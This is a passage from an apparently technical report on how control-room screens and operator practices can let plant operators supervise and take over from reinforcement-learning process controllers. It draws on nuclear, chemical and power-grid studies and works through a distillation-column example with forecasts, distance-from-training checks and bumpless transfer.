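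The experiment involved six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The crews worked in a Halden simulator of that 1,200 MW plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

Every crew used three sets of displays with the same alarms: traditional, advanced and ecological. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels on screens. The advanced set kept the same diagrams of pipes and valves and added small trend charts and some graphics.

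After about seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios. The plant's procedures covered the faults in only three of them. Experts had written down the ideal response in advance, and one of them watched each crew and awarded up to three points for each item in that response. The researchers scored the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it, and statistically adjusted the scores for differences in workload.

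Overall, the choice of display made no significant difference (*p* = 0.41). The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only with faults that the procedures did not cover. This combined effect was significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in the scores. The theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, when operators had to solve the unfamiliar problem, but none appeared.

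Only six operators took part, and the expert who scored them could presumably see which displays they were using. Still, the advantage appeared where a supervisor of a learned controller most needs it, because a controller can mask a fault for hours before any alarm. The experiment provides no evidence that a balance display also helps after the operator takes over.

### Showing where the plant is heading

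A trend chart shows the past, and operators extend it in their heads. A predictive display draws the extension for them. The simplest kind calculates the value *τ* seconds ahead from the present value *y*, its rate of change and the change in that rate:

$$\hat y(t+\tau)=y+\dot y\,\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}\ddot y\,\tau^2$$

A more elaborate kind of predictive display runs a simulation of the plant faster than real time. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) compared this kind with the simpler one at Loughborough University. Fifteen undergraduates tried to keep two pointers near the middle of their scales while random disturbances pushed them away. They could see only one pointer at a time. The pointers moved at one of three speeds, with five students assigned to each speed.

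On average, students kept the pointers within limits for longer with either kind of forecast than with none. With slow pointers, the simple formula worked about as well as the simulation, though students had to work the controls harder. With faster pointers, the simulation was clearly better.

A longer forecast did not always help more. The simulation could not predict new disturbances, so the far end of the forecast line was often wrong. With the fastest pointers, the best forecast length fell from about 23 seconds to 15 and then to 10 as the disturbances grew. A poor forecast can also do harm. In an earlier experiment with a simulated chemical reactor, Goillau applied the simple formula to badly smoothed readings, and participants made less product with that forecast than with none.

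Goillau's last experiment used experienced operators and a real 90-gallon reactor vessel at Warren Spring Laboratory. The vessel held water instead of chemicals, and a computer simulated the reaction and heated the vessel to match. A chart recorder used one pen to draw the present value and three others to draw straight-line forecasts for 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead. Eight operators worked both with and without forecasts, which showed temperature for four of them and acidity (pH) for the other four.

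| Forecast | Average profit per batch without it | With it | Statistically significant? | Operators' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | £80 | £138 | Yes | Nice to see, but of little practical use |
| pH | £70 | £78 | No | Desirable, but not accurate enough |

All four operators with the temperature forecast improved by a similar amount, which is why such a small experiment could give a clear result. But the forecast did not significantly reduce temperature variation, so it is unclear how it raised profit. The operators thought the temperature varied too little to need a forecast. Goillau suggests that they may have used the information without realizing it. A company that relied only on their opinions would probably have dropped the more useful display.

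The pH changed faster than the temperature, and a straight-line forecast could not follow it well. Forecasting also magnifies measurement errors. If two pH readings taken ten seconds apart are each off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the estimated slope is off by 0.02 per second. That adds an error of 0.6 to the 30-second forecast, although operators had to keep the pH within one unit of its target. Smoothing the readings reduces this error but makes the forecast slower to respond. One operator relied on the pH forecast until the pen plotting the 30-second forecast drifted, and eventually gave up on it.

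In *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid*, Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988) tested five displays with the operators of a 5 MW research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The displays combined the present state, rates of change and forecasts in different ways. The researchers concluded that forecasts would help most with operations that operators seldom perform. Operators seldom have to take over from a reliable controller, so a forecast may be more useful after a takeover than in normal running.

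The people in these trials controlled the process themselves. When a learned controller is in charge, extending the current trend can mislead. If the column's level is 54% and rising by one point a minute, a straight-line forecast gives 64% in ten minutes, even if the policy is about to open a valve and bring the level down. A useful forecast has to include the policy's future actions, so engineers must run the policy together with a simulation of the plant. Any error in the simulation affects the forecast, just as it affects counterfactual explanations.

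### Showing what the automation is doing and why

Balance displays and forecasts can leave operators unsure what the controller will do and why. Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The best-known model of transparency, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), comes from military research on people working with software agents. It has three levels, each adding to the one before.

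| Level | Information added | Example for the column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current action and goal | Closing the steam valve from 40% to 35% to hold the level at 50% |
| 2 | Reason | The waste heat has become hotter |
| 3 | Projected outcome | The level should be back at 50% in 12 minutes |

An operator at Yokkaichi who saw a valve move had little more than the first part of level 1 of the SAT model. Experiments on adding the rest have had mixed results. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of the model in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. More transparency improved performance in some tests but not in others. Its effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some aspects of it. Its effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and several studies reported no observations of situation awareness.

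One reason for the mixed results is that designers interpreted the levels differently. Skraaning and colleagues found that the same kind of information was assigned to different levels in different interfaces, even by researchers at the laboratory that developed the model. They conclude that it is too early to treat the model as validated. The tests also concerned military decision aids, which are quite different from a controller that continuously adjusts valves.

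Some experiments have found clear benefits. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants who managed several robots with the help of a software agent performed better when the agent was more transparent, and their workload and response time didn't increase. In earlier research, these benefits came with a higher workload and slower responses.

Other work suggests that information helps mainly when people can use it to make a decision. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when the system also recommended what to do. The type of information matters too. In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants received advice on collision problems from an aid, but did not benefit from seeing how confident the aid was. Their trust in the aid was also only weakly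 related to how often they followed it, so a display that raises operators' trust may do little to change what they do.

When a learned controller sets valves directly, operators don't decide on each move. They mainly decide whether to let the controller keep running, so the most useful information may be whatever would change that decision. This is an inference from experiments on advice, and testing it would require giving operators a controller that sometimes needs to be stopped.

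The evidence closest to a plant comes from licensed nuclear crews. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in realistic simulators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing in individual parts of the plant, including interlocks, controllers and automatic programs. Such a display might show that an interlock is holding a valve shut. The results supported the expectation that these displays would improve the crews' performance.

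In the third experiment, automation took over the steps of operating procedures and a separate display showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in extending the principle from component automation to software that acts more like a crew member.

A learned controller could belong in either group. It moves valves, like the automation in the first two experiments, but it also coordinates them towards a goal that no single valve shows. The experiments also changed both the kind of automation and where operators saw its activity, so either could have caused the problem. If the separate display was the cause, showing a learned controller's limits and targets beside the valves they affect could still work. If the cause was that people find it hard to follow automation that makes a series of choices, better placement would help less.

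Designers hide some automation on purpose. Skraaning and colleagues point out that engineers in fields such as computer networks use "transparency" in the opposite sense, for technology that works so smoothly users do not notice it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers designed an automatic function that pushes the aircraft's nose down to work unnoticed. Two of these aircraft crashed after the function acted on faulty sensor data. A learned controller that appears on the screen as an ordinary control loop is also partly hidden.

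### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

AI can also help operators by advising them while they keep control. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built a reinforcement learning aid for a simulator of a plant that makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. Participants read the aid's suggestions and made the changes themselves.

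The aid combines two methods. The first is a probability model, built mainly from the plant's physical equations, that checks for contradictory readings. For instance, if the nitrogen supply to a tank is on automatic but almost no nitrogen is flowing, the model infers that the automatic control has failed. It then projects the next ten minutes, minute by minute, under different actions, and weights the probability of each accident by its cost.

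Suppose a tank failure would cost $1 million, and the risk of one is 2% if the plant stays on automatic and 0.1% under manual control. The expected losses are $20,000 and $1,000, so the model recommends manual control. The model can only recommend a range for the nitrogen flow, such as 4 to 7 m³/h. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses an exact value, in this case 5.6. If the agent's value is outside the range, the aid shows the range instead.

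The experiment had 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had the aid. They dealt with three faults. In the first, the tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, its main nitrogen supply failed and participants had to switch to a slow backup. The third was a fault in the heat-recovery section that participants could not repair from the control room and that threatened to overheat the reactor.

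| Measure | Result for the group with the aid |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to correct the fault | Better in the first two scenarios; no significant difference in the third |
| Answers to questions about the situation during the task | Significantly worse overall |
| Participants' own rating of their awareness | No significant difference |
| Overall workload rating | No significant difference |
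| Frustration | Significantly lower |
| Average heart rate | Lower, at the borderline of significance |

According to the paper's abstract, the aid can reduce workload, but only one of the six workload ratings, frustration, differed significantly. The loss of awareness is also uncertain, because it appeared in participants' answers to questions but not in their self-ratings. The answers are probably better evidence, because they were collected while participants were working, and people who have missed something may not know it when they rate themselves.

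Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants with the aid came to depend on it, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. Eye-tracking data in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* fit this explanation. During a critical alarm, participants with the aid looked mostly at its suggestions and the control they had to adjust, and less at the procedures.

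That paper analyses the same experiment in more detail, so it is not independent confirmation. Situation awareness was higher with the aid according to the abstract, but lower according to the results section. Participants who had the aid acted faster and set the controls closer to the values that experts had prescribed. Consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The aid was least effective in the third scenario, which brought an overload of alarms. Participants with the aid had trouble following its suggestions precisely, became less accurate and reported a heavier task load.

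*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* summarises a 2012 study in which advice also improved speed and accuracy. When 32 graduate students used an aid to choose the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant, errors and decision time both fell by 25%. The study did not measure situation awareness, so it cannot show whether these students also lost awareness.

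### When people ignore the advice

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger experiment that included the formaldehyde one, with 92 participants in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and alarms without priorities. The second had paper procedures and alarms colour-coded by priority. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI aid as well. On average, the second group rated the support from its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, so users did not automatically find newer technology more helpful.

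*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports observations that help to explain this. Many participants with the aid preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time for the full procedure. Several did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following it.

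The AI aid and the procedures often gave the same information in different words. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought that they conflicted, became confused and stopped using the aid. An operator could face the same problem when a learned controller departs from the written procedure, except that the controller will already have acted, for example by moving a valve.

Ordinary design faults also had serious effects. The buttons for closing a window and for triggering an emergency shutdown were both blue, and one participant shut the plant down while trying to close the window. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the other alarms. Operators have to notice an AI's advice amid the same alarms.

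### From good advice to a controller that can be wrong

The students in the formaldehyde experiments had about an hour of training and then worked through three faults in another hour. Professionals who know the plant might check the aid's suggestions more critically, or might rely on them more after months of correct ones. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the aid mainly when time is too short for the normal procedure, so that operators continue to work problems out for themselves. Some participants chose to do this, but the experiment did not compare it with using the aid all the time.

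The experiment was also not designed to measure the harm from lower awareness, because the researchers treated the aid's suggestions as correct. Lower awareness becomes dangerous when the advice is wrong, for instance because a sensor has failed or the model does not include the fault.

A learned controller acts whether or not operators follow its reasoning, so they cannot keep their understanding by choosing when to ask for help. Researchers could study this in the formaldehyde simulator with few changes. They could let the reinforcement learning agent set the nitrogen flow itself, give a balance display to half of a group of professional operators, and introduce a false pressure reading in some runs. They could then record how soon each operator stopped the agent and how often operators stopped it when it was right.

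## What should the screen for a learned controller show?

Companies that run learned controllers have published little about what their operators see, so the screen described here is a worked example for the butadiene column. It shows the answers to eight questions an operator may have about the controller.

### The column at 3 p.m. on a hot day

It is 30 °C outside. The unit that supplies the waste heat has slowed down, but nobody in the control room knows yet. In the past hour, the waste-heat stream has cooled from 80 °C to 65 °C. It still leaves the column's heater at 60 °C, so each kilogram now delivers a quarter of the usual heat. The level has risen from 50% to 54%, and the policy has opened the heat-recovery valve in response, as it did in training.

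| Operator's question | Reading at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Who or what is moving each valve? | Policy, both valves, since 6:10 a.m. |
| What is the controller trading off? | Level 4 points above target; lowering it by 1 point in 15 minutes takes 10 kg more steam; product purity is not in the reward |
| How much can each valve still move? | Heat-recovery valve at 85%, up 15 points in an hour, limit 90%: 20 minutes left at this rate. Steam valve at 38%, steady |
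| Where is the level heading? | 51% by 4 p.m. (range 49–53%); the 2 p.m. forecast for now was 50% |
| Did the policy or a limit set the last move? | Policy; limits clipped 29 of 1,440 moves in the past day (2%) |
| Did training cover conditions like these? | Unusual: waste heat is cool for such a hot day |
| What would the fallback controller do? | Open the steam valve to 46% over 15 minutes |
| What changed at the last retraining? | Since Monday, the heat-recovery valve opens 3 points further when the level is above 53% |

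The valve is close to the end of its travel, the last forecast was four points too low, the conditions are unusual, and the fallback would use steam instead. Together, these readings should prompt an operator to check the waste heat. No single one of them proves that something is wrong, since forecasts are sometimes inaccurate and valves sometimes open a long way for good reasons.

### What each reading needs, and how it can mislead

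To show who or what is moving a valve, the screen needs the valve's mode, the time of the last change and the measured position. The mode can mislead because it shows who or what is allowed to move the valve, but not which command reached it. In the buildings where Luo and colleagues tested their controller, the building's own system checked each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment. The screen should therefore show the positions that the policy computed, the DCS sent and the valve reported. At Milford Haven, even the reported position was wrong, so operators still need to compare it with the flow.

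To show the trade-off, engineers have to convert the reward into plant units. If each point of the steam valve admits 40 kg of steam an hour, opening it one more point for 15 minutes uses an extra 10 kg, which in the earlier example lowered the level by one point. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, a collection of requirements drawn from published research, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) ask designers to tell users what the automation did not consider, which is why the screen mentions purity. The conversion can still mislead, because it reflects what engineers put in the reward, which may not be what the plant needs today.

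The screen can calculate a valve's remaining travel from its recent positions and its limits. In the leaking tank, the inlet valve was 81.3% open after three hours and opening by 6.25 points an hour. The screen would therefore have shown, five hours before the low-level alarm, that the valve would be fully open in three hours. The screen should also show the heat delivered beside the position of the heat-recovery valve, because opening that valve by its last five points will add little heat while the stream is cool.

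This reading also helps with a disagreement about how automation should fail. McDermott and colleagues want it to degrade gracefully, so operators have time to recover, while Bainbridge wanted it to fail obviously. Designers can let a controller keep compensating for a fault if operators can see how much longer it can do so.

A computer predicts the next hour by running the policy with a simulator of the column. It repeats the run with different plausible feeds and weather to get a range. All the runs share the simulator's errors, so a narrow range can make a wrong forecast look trustworthy. The screen therefore shows past forecasts beside what actually happened. If a range is meant to contain nine outcomes in ten, three misses in five separate forecasts would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

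A record of clipped moves shows whether the policy keeps choosing moves beyond its limits. A low count does not show that the moves within the limits are good, and in some designs the count is uninformative. Luo and colleagues' controller, for example, rules out forbidden moves before choosing one, so its choice never needs clipping, even when a limit determined it. The screen for such a controller would have to show the move it would have made without the limit.

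The fallback reading assumes that this column, unlike the one at Yokkaichi, has a PID loop that can hold the level with the steam valve. If that loop runs in the background, it can give absurd readings. For example, if the policy leaves the level at 52% for hours to save steam, the loop's accumulated-error term grows until its output is a fully open valve. To prevent this, engineers make the idle loop follow the valve's real position. But then the loop's starting point always matches the policy's, and an operator may think the loop has independently confirmed the policy's choice. The useful reading is where the fallback would move the valve next.

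After retraining a controller, engineers can run the old and new policies on the same recorded conditions and list the largest differences. The list covers only recorded conditions, so an empty list doesn't mean that the new policy will handle a rare fault as the old one did.

### Measuring distance from the training range

A simple check compares each reading with the range it had in training, but it misses unusual combinations. On this afternoon, 30 °C outside and waste heat at 65 °C are each normal, but the training data contained almost no cases of both together.

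The Mahalanobis distance takes such combinations into account. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be how many standard deviations the two readings lie from their training averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The squared distance is

$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose that in training the outdoor temperature averaged 15 °C and the waste heat averaged 80 °C, each with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and that their correlation was 0.8. The afternoon's outdoor temperature of 30 °C is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its waste heat of 65 °C is 1.5 below, so *D*² is 22.5. If the waste heat were 95 °C, both readings would be 1.5 standard deviations above average and *D*² would be only 2.5.

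Engineers then have to choose the value of *D*² that triggers a warning. If the training data follow a bell curve, the share of familiar readings above a threshold *c* is $e^{-c/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 flags one familiar reading in 1,000. With one check a minute, that makes about 526 false warnings a year. If the plant enters unfamiliar conditions twice a year, fewer than 1% of the warnings are real. Raising the threshold to 23.0 cuts the false warnings to about five a year, but the afternoon's reading of 22.5 no longer triggers a warning.

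The distance becomes less sensitive to any one reading as more are added. Luo and colleagues gave their controller 50 measurements, for which *D*² is typically about 50 and often varies by 10 either way, so a fault that adds 20 barely stands out. Engineers can compute separate distances for small groups of related readings. If a plant runs differently in summer and winter, they can also measure the distance to the nearest recorded conditions instead of the average.

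The other common method trains several networks and measures how much they disagree. Luo and colleagues gave all their networks the same structure but different random starting weights, and fed them the data in different orders. Such networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data. Suppose five of them predict the column's level after a valve move:

| Conditions | Five predictions (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
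|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50.8, 50.9, 51.0, 51.1, 51.2 | 51 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar | 47, 50, 51, 52, 55 | 51 | 2.6 |

The two rows have the same average, but the second is much less reliable. Luo and colleagues added a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted reading and compared the total with the limit. With a limit of 53% and a multiple of 1, their method would allow the move in the first row (51.14%) and reject the one in the second (53.6%).

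Disagreement can also cause false alarms, such as when the data are sparse but the conditions are harmless. It can miss real problems too, because the networks learn from the same data. If the waste-heat stream was always hot in those data, all five networks may predict, with little disagreement, that opening the heat-recovery valve will lower the level even when the stream is cool. The Mahalanobis distance would flag the cool stream, so it is worth using both methods.

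The operator may also be unable to see when the controller is uncertain. Google's data-centre controller discards low-confidence actions, according to Gamble and Gao. This is sensible, but the operator should be able to see when the controller has discarded most of its options.

### How good are the warnings?

The best evidence comes from electricity grids, where researchers have trained controllers to prevent overloaded lines. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition with 100 participants, in which controllers had to run a simulated grid and warn a human operator when their actions might fail. The organisers gave each controller an "attention budget". Each alarm used one unit of the budget, which refilled at 1.5 units a day and could never exceed three. Alarms counted only if they came between 10 minutes and an hour before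 a blackout.

The winner kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning in five of the eight it lost. In the other three, its alarm came too late. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it ran. Many of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since a controller can be in real difficulty and recover, but an operator would have had to investigate all of them.

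The organisers also found that a better controller's failures can be harder to warn about. They tested a set of alarm rules on two controllers, both of which eventually failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. The rules gave successful warnings in 21 scenarios for a controller that did nothing, but in only 13 for one that searched for good actions. The do-nothing controller failed because of obvious problems that the other had already solved. Operators of a good learned controller can therefore expect its remaining failures to be the ones that simple alarms miss.

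Learned warnings can also be wrong. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024), the best model correctly predicted in 87% of cases whether the grid would survive. An operator cannot work out from that figure how many warnings would be false, because that also depends on how rare failures are.

Operators also need to be able to act on a warning. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that keep workers involved in automated decisions, argues that showing uncertainty is useless if the operator has no authority to act on it. The phone calls at Yokkaichi show why a company should decide what operators may do about a warning before one appears.

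### Screens for power-grid operators

Grid operators prevent overloads mainly by switching connections at substations, which is cheap, or by paying power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch. There are so many possible switching actions that the problem is attractive for reinforcement learning.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposes "hypervision", which replaces scattered monitoring screens with one interface through which the operator and an assistant exchange information. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype assistant that the Austrian company enliteAI later built. When a line is about to overload, a learned agent searches for remedies and presents a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator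 can test each option in a simulation and confirms the best one.

Their results also show why the screen should give a range around the expected outcome. The team planned switching actions from one forecast and then changed the wind power. More than 75% of the actions still reduced the overload, but a few left it far worse than doing nothing would have. An operator who saw only the expected outcome could not tell the harmful actions from the helpful ones.

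The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT already uses an AI aid, GridOptions, in a control room. It finds sets of remedies by optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, and operators carry out the ones they choose. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users. Every operator completed 11 tasks, some with help, and they rated their trust in AI aids at 69 out of 100. Three of them rated usability at 92 and workload at zero, but the researchers had chosen two of the three because they did well in the tasks. The test included no poor suggestions from the AI, so it did not test whether operators would catch the tool's mistakes.

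A European research project, AI4REALNET, is combining learned grid agents with a shared interface. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) lists the interface's features as a live view of the grid, a timeline of past events, notifications of risks and suggestions that operators can adopt. Separate components predict when an agent will fail, estimate uncertainty and explain decisions. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page classes the software as a "sandbox" project, which means it is at an early stage. AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, and plans to measure operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

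The table compares these tools with the column's screen and marks what supports each element.

| Element | Closest feature in the grid tools | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is in control | None needed, since operators approve or carry out every action | Evidence: nuclear crews did better when displays showed what individual controllers and interlocks were doing |
| Goals in plant units | Overload, redispatch and switching for each plan | Judgement and published guidance |
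| Valve trend and remaining travel | Load on each line against its limit | Indirect evidence from balance displays; nobody has tested remaining travel |
| Predicted path | Simulated effect of each option | Evidence from people controlling a process themselves; judgement for a learned controller |
| Policy or limit | None described | Evidence for showing interlocks; judgement for counting clipped moves |
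| Distance from training | Failure prediction and uncertainty estimates | Evidence from simulations, not from operators |
| Fallback's next move | GridOptions shows a default strategy beside the alternatives | Judgement |
| Changes at retraining | None described | Judgement |

Most of the gaps exist because the grid tools advise rather than act. An operator sees each proposal before anything happens, so there is no need to work out who or what made a change. When a controller acts by itself, the screen has to show this afterwards.

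### Twenty frozen scenes

Before a plant relies on such a screen, it can test whether operators can use it to predict what the controller will do. An engineer picks 20 moments from recorded or simulated operation and freezes the screen at each one, leaving it visible so that the operator doesn't have to rely on memory. The operator predicts whether the steam valve will open, hold or close over the next five minutes, and the engineer compares the answer with what the controller did.

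Someone who guesses has a one-in-three chance on each scene. The probability of getting at least 12 right is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac13\right)^k\left(\tfrac23\right)^{20-k}\approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3%. The three answers should be correct about equally often, so that nobody can pass by always answering "hold". The engineer also has to hide the predicted path, because an operator who can read the next move from the forecast does not need to understand the controller.

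A pass shows only that the operator probably did better than guessing. Someone who can predict only 60% of the controller's moves still passes about 60% of the time. If 30 operators all guessed, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one passed. An operator could also get 16 scenes right while missing all four that contain a fault, so those four need their own score.

Predicting a move correctly also doesn't show that an operator can judge it. Asking a second question in each scene, whether the controller should stay on, would test this. Even then, operators taking the test are told when to look, while on a real shift they have to notice the problem themselves. They may also need a new test after the policy is retrained.

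The test can also show whether the screen helps, if half the operators use it and the other half use the plant's existing displays for the same scenes. An element that doesn't improve either answer probably shouldn't be on the screen permanently.

### How much should be visible at once?

An operator can manage eight readings for one column, but ten learned controllers would have 80. Operators may also have little attention to spare. *Building smarter grids with AI* reports up to 200 alarm messages a minute at the Portuguese grid company E-REDES, where only about 10% of 8.6 million historical alarm records were relevant. An operator could easily miss a warning about unfamiliar conditions among so many alarms.

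The screen could match what it shows to the time the operator has. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to TenneT operators think aloud as they worked, and found that the operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Their proposed interface shows one quick plan for an emergency and several alternatives for the next day. It also includes a timeline of the next 48 hours and alerts for when a plan stops being effective. They have not yet tested it with operators.

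For the column, this suggests always showing the control mode, the remaining travel and any warning of unfamiliar conditions. The forecast and the fallback's next move could open beside them when an operator selects a valve, and the changes from retraining could appear at the start of a shift. This layout is a judgement, and Bullemer and colleagues warn against designing screens by copying piping diagrams or only asking operators what they want, because people can't easily list everything they use. They recommend also studying how the team communicates, the steps its procedures require, how operators run the plant in practice and the equipment's limits.

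### Is an easier controller worth the cost?

Engineers can also make the controller easier to follow instead of adding to the screen. The grid assistant gives a rare measurement of what such a choice might cost. Operators can set a preference between redispatch and switching. Each switching action takes the grid further from its normal layout, which operators presumably know best. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested five settings on days with overloads:

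| Preference for switching | Switching actions (% of switching-only plan) | Redispatch (% of redispatch-only plan) | Overload left (% of doing nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 95.7 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 20.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 84.6 | 3.4 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 5.20 |

Lowering the preference from 0.75 to 0.5 cuts switching by a third but requires six times as much redispatch. The remaining overload hardly changes, so staying closer to the familiar layout mostly costs money. However, nobody asked operators whether the plans with fewer switching actions were easier to follow.

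Besides costing money, slowing a controller down can make a disturbance worse. In the simplified column example, the level rises by one point every 15 minutes for each point the steam valve is short. Suppose the waste heat fails and the steam valve has to open by 12 points. If the controller may move it by only two points every 15 minutes, the level rises by 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 points before the valve catches up. With six points per move, the level rises by only six. Engineers could allow fast moves only in a disturbance, but then operators would first see the controller move fast when something had already gone wrong.

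A simpler controller is not always less efficient, as Brandner and Lucia showed in simulation with their readable recipes. They also report that tuning an existing recipe needs much less training data than ordinary reinforcement learning. Google, by contrast, gave up some energy savings for safety by deliberately keeping its data-centre controller within a narrow operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. Each time the range widens, the controller saves more energy but also enters conditions in which its operators have never watched it work.

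## How can operators stay able to take over?

An operator who sees on the screen that a controller is going wrong still has to take over. The operator may have half an hour to do this or hardly any time, and may not have run the plant by hand for years.

### The time a takeover needs

A takeover has five steps. The operator notices a problem, gets oriented, decides what to do, transfers control and stabilises the plant. The time available for all five is roughly

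$$\text{time left}=\frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{speed of drift towards it}}$$

Suppose a reactor's temperature is rising by 0.1 °C a minute. If it is 3 °C below the point where the reactor becomes unsafe, the operator has 30 minutes to act. If an optimiser has already raised the temperature to within 0.5 °C of that point to get more product, the operator has five minutes.

| Step | What the operator does | Assumed time (minutes) |
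|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that the temperature is rising when the controller should be holding it | 3 |
| Orient | Finds out what is wrong, what the controller has done about it and how far the valves can still move | 10 |
| Decide | Chooses whether to leave the controller on, fall back to simpler control or shut down | 2 |
| Transfer | Switches the controller off and takes over the valves | 1 |
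| Stabilise | Moves the valves and waits for the temperature to stop rising | 8 |

On these assumptions, a takeover takes 24 minutes. An operator who has 30 minutes before the temperature reaches its limit can finish in time, but one who has only five minutes will still be getting oriented when that happens.

Orientation takes longest and is hard to shorten. The manual operators Bainbridge describes gave themselves 15 to 30 minutes for it before each shift. This was a habit, not a measured minimum, and someone already on shift knows something about the plant. But an operator who has spent the past hour on another unit may know little more about the reactor than one who has just arrived.

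The formula assumes a steady drift. If the drift doubles every five minutes, as it might in a runaway reaction, the process drifts 3 °C in about 12 minutes instead of 30. The treater at Institute exploded 12 minutes after its circulation stopped.

Engineers can also use the formula to choose a margin. If the temperature rises 0.1 °C a minute, the reactor has to run 2.4 °C below the limit to give operators 24 minutes, and the company has to accept the lost production.

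The operator can also gain time by slowing the drift. Suppose that cutting the feed slows the drift to 0.02 °C a minute. An operator who starts with five minutes and cuts the feed after two has 0.3 °C left, which now lasts 15 minutes. Bainbridge describes gaining time in this way with "overlearned" responses, which are practised until they need almost no thought. She warns that operators must practise them often on a realistic simulator, and that engineers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure they have covered every kind. For example, cutting the feed would be a mistake if the reactor depended on the cold feed for cooling.

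### Transferring control without a jump

When an operator switches a controller to manual, the valve normally stays where it was. If the policy has opened the column's heat-recovery valve to 85% to admit a cold stream, the valve stays at 85% and the operator has to correct it.

Handing the valve to a PID loop can cause a sudden jump. Take a loop for the column's steam valve with a resting position of 30%, a gain *K* of 2 and an integral time *T*ᵢ of 20 minutes, and ignore the rate-of-change term. The level is four points above its setpoint, and the policy is holding the valve at 35%. If the idle loop has been accumulating that error for an hour, its output is

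$$30+2\left(4+\frac{4\times 60}{20}\right)=62\%$$

At the switch, the valve would jump from 35% to 62%, adding a new disturbance to the original fault. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which resets the accumulated term at the switch so that the loop's output equals the valve's actual position. Here the term must be −1.5, because 30 + 2(4 − 1.5) = 35. The loop then starts from 35% and opens the valve by 0.4 percentage points a minute while the error stays at 4.

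Some loops also keep their setpoint equal to the current reading while they are off. If the level is 54% when an operator switches such a loop on, the controller holds it at 54%. To bring the level back to 50%, the operator has to enter 50% as the setpoint.

Operators can take over in stages. Where an optimiser only sends setpoints to PID loops, the operator can switch off the optimiser and leave the loops in automatic. The loops then hold each level and temperature at its last setpoint while the operator works out what is happening. If one loop is part of the problem, the operator can switch only that loop to manual.

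A learned controller that moves the valves directly, as at Yokkaichi, has no such intermediate stage unless engineers build loops for it to fall back on.

If engineers trained a learned controller with both valves free, it may be outside its training range when an operator takes over one valve and holds it fixed. An MPC controller, by contrast, includes the fixed valve in its next calculation and plans the other moves around it. Engineers should test such partial takeovers of a learned controller in a simulator before they allow them on the plant.

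### Which mode is active?

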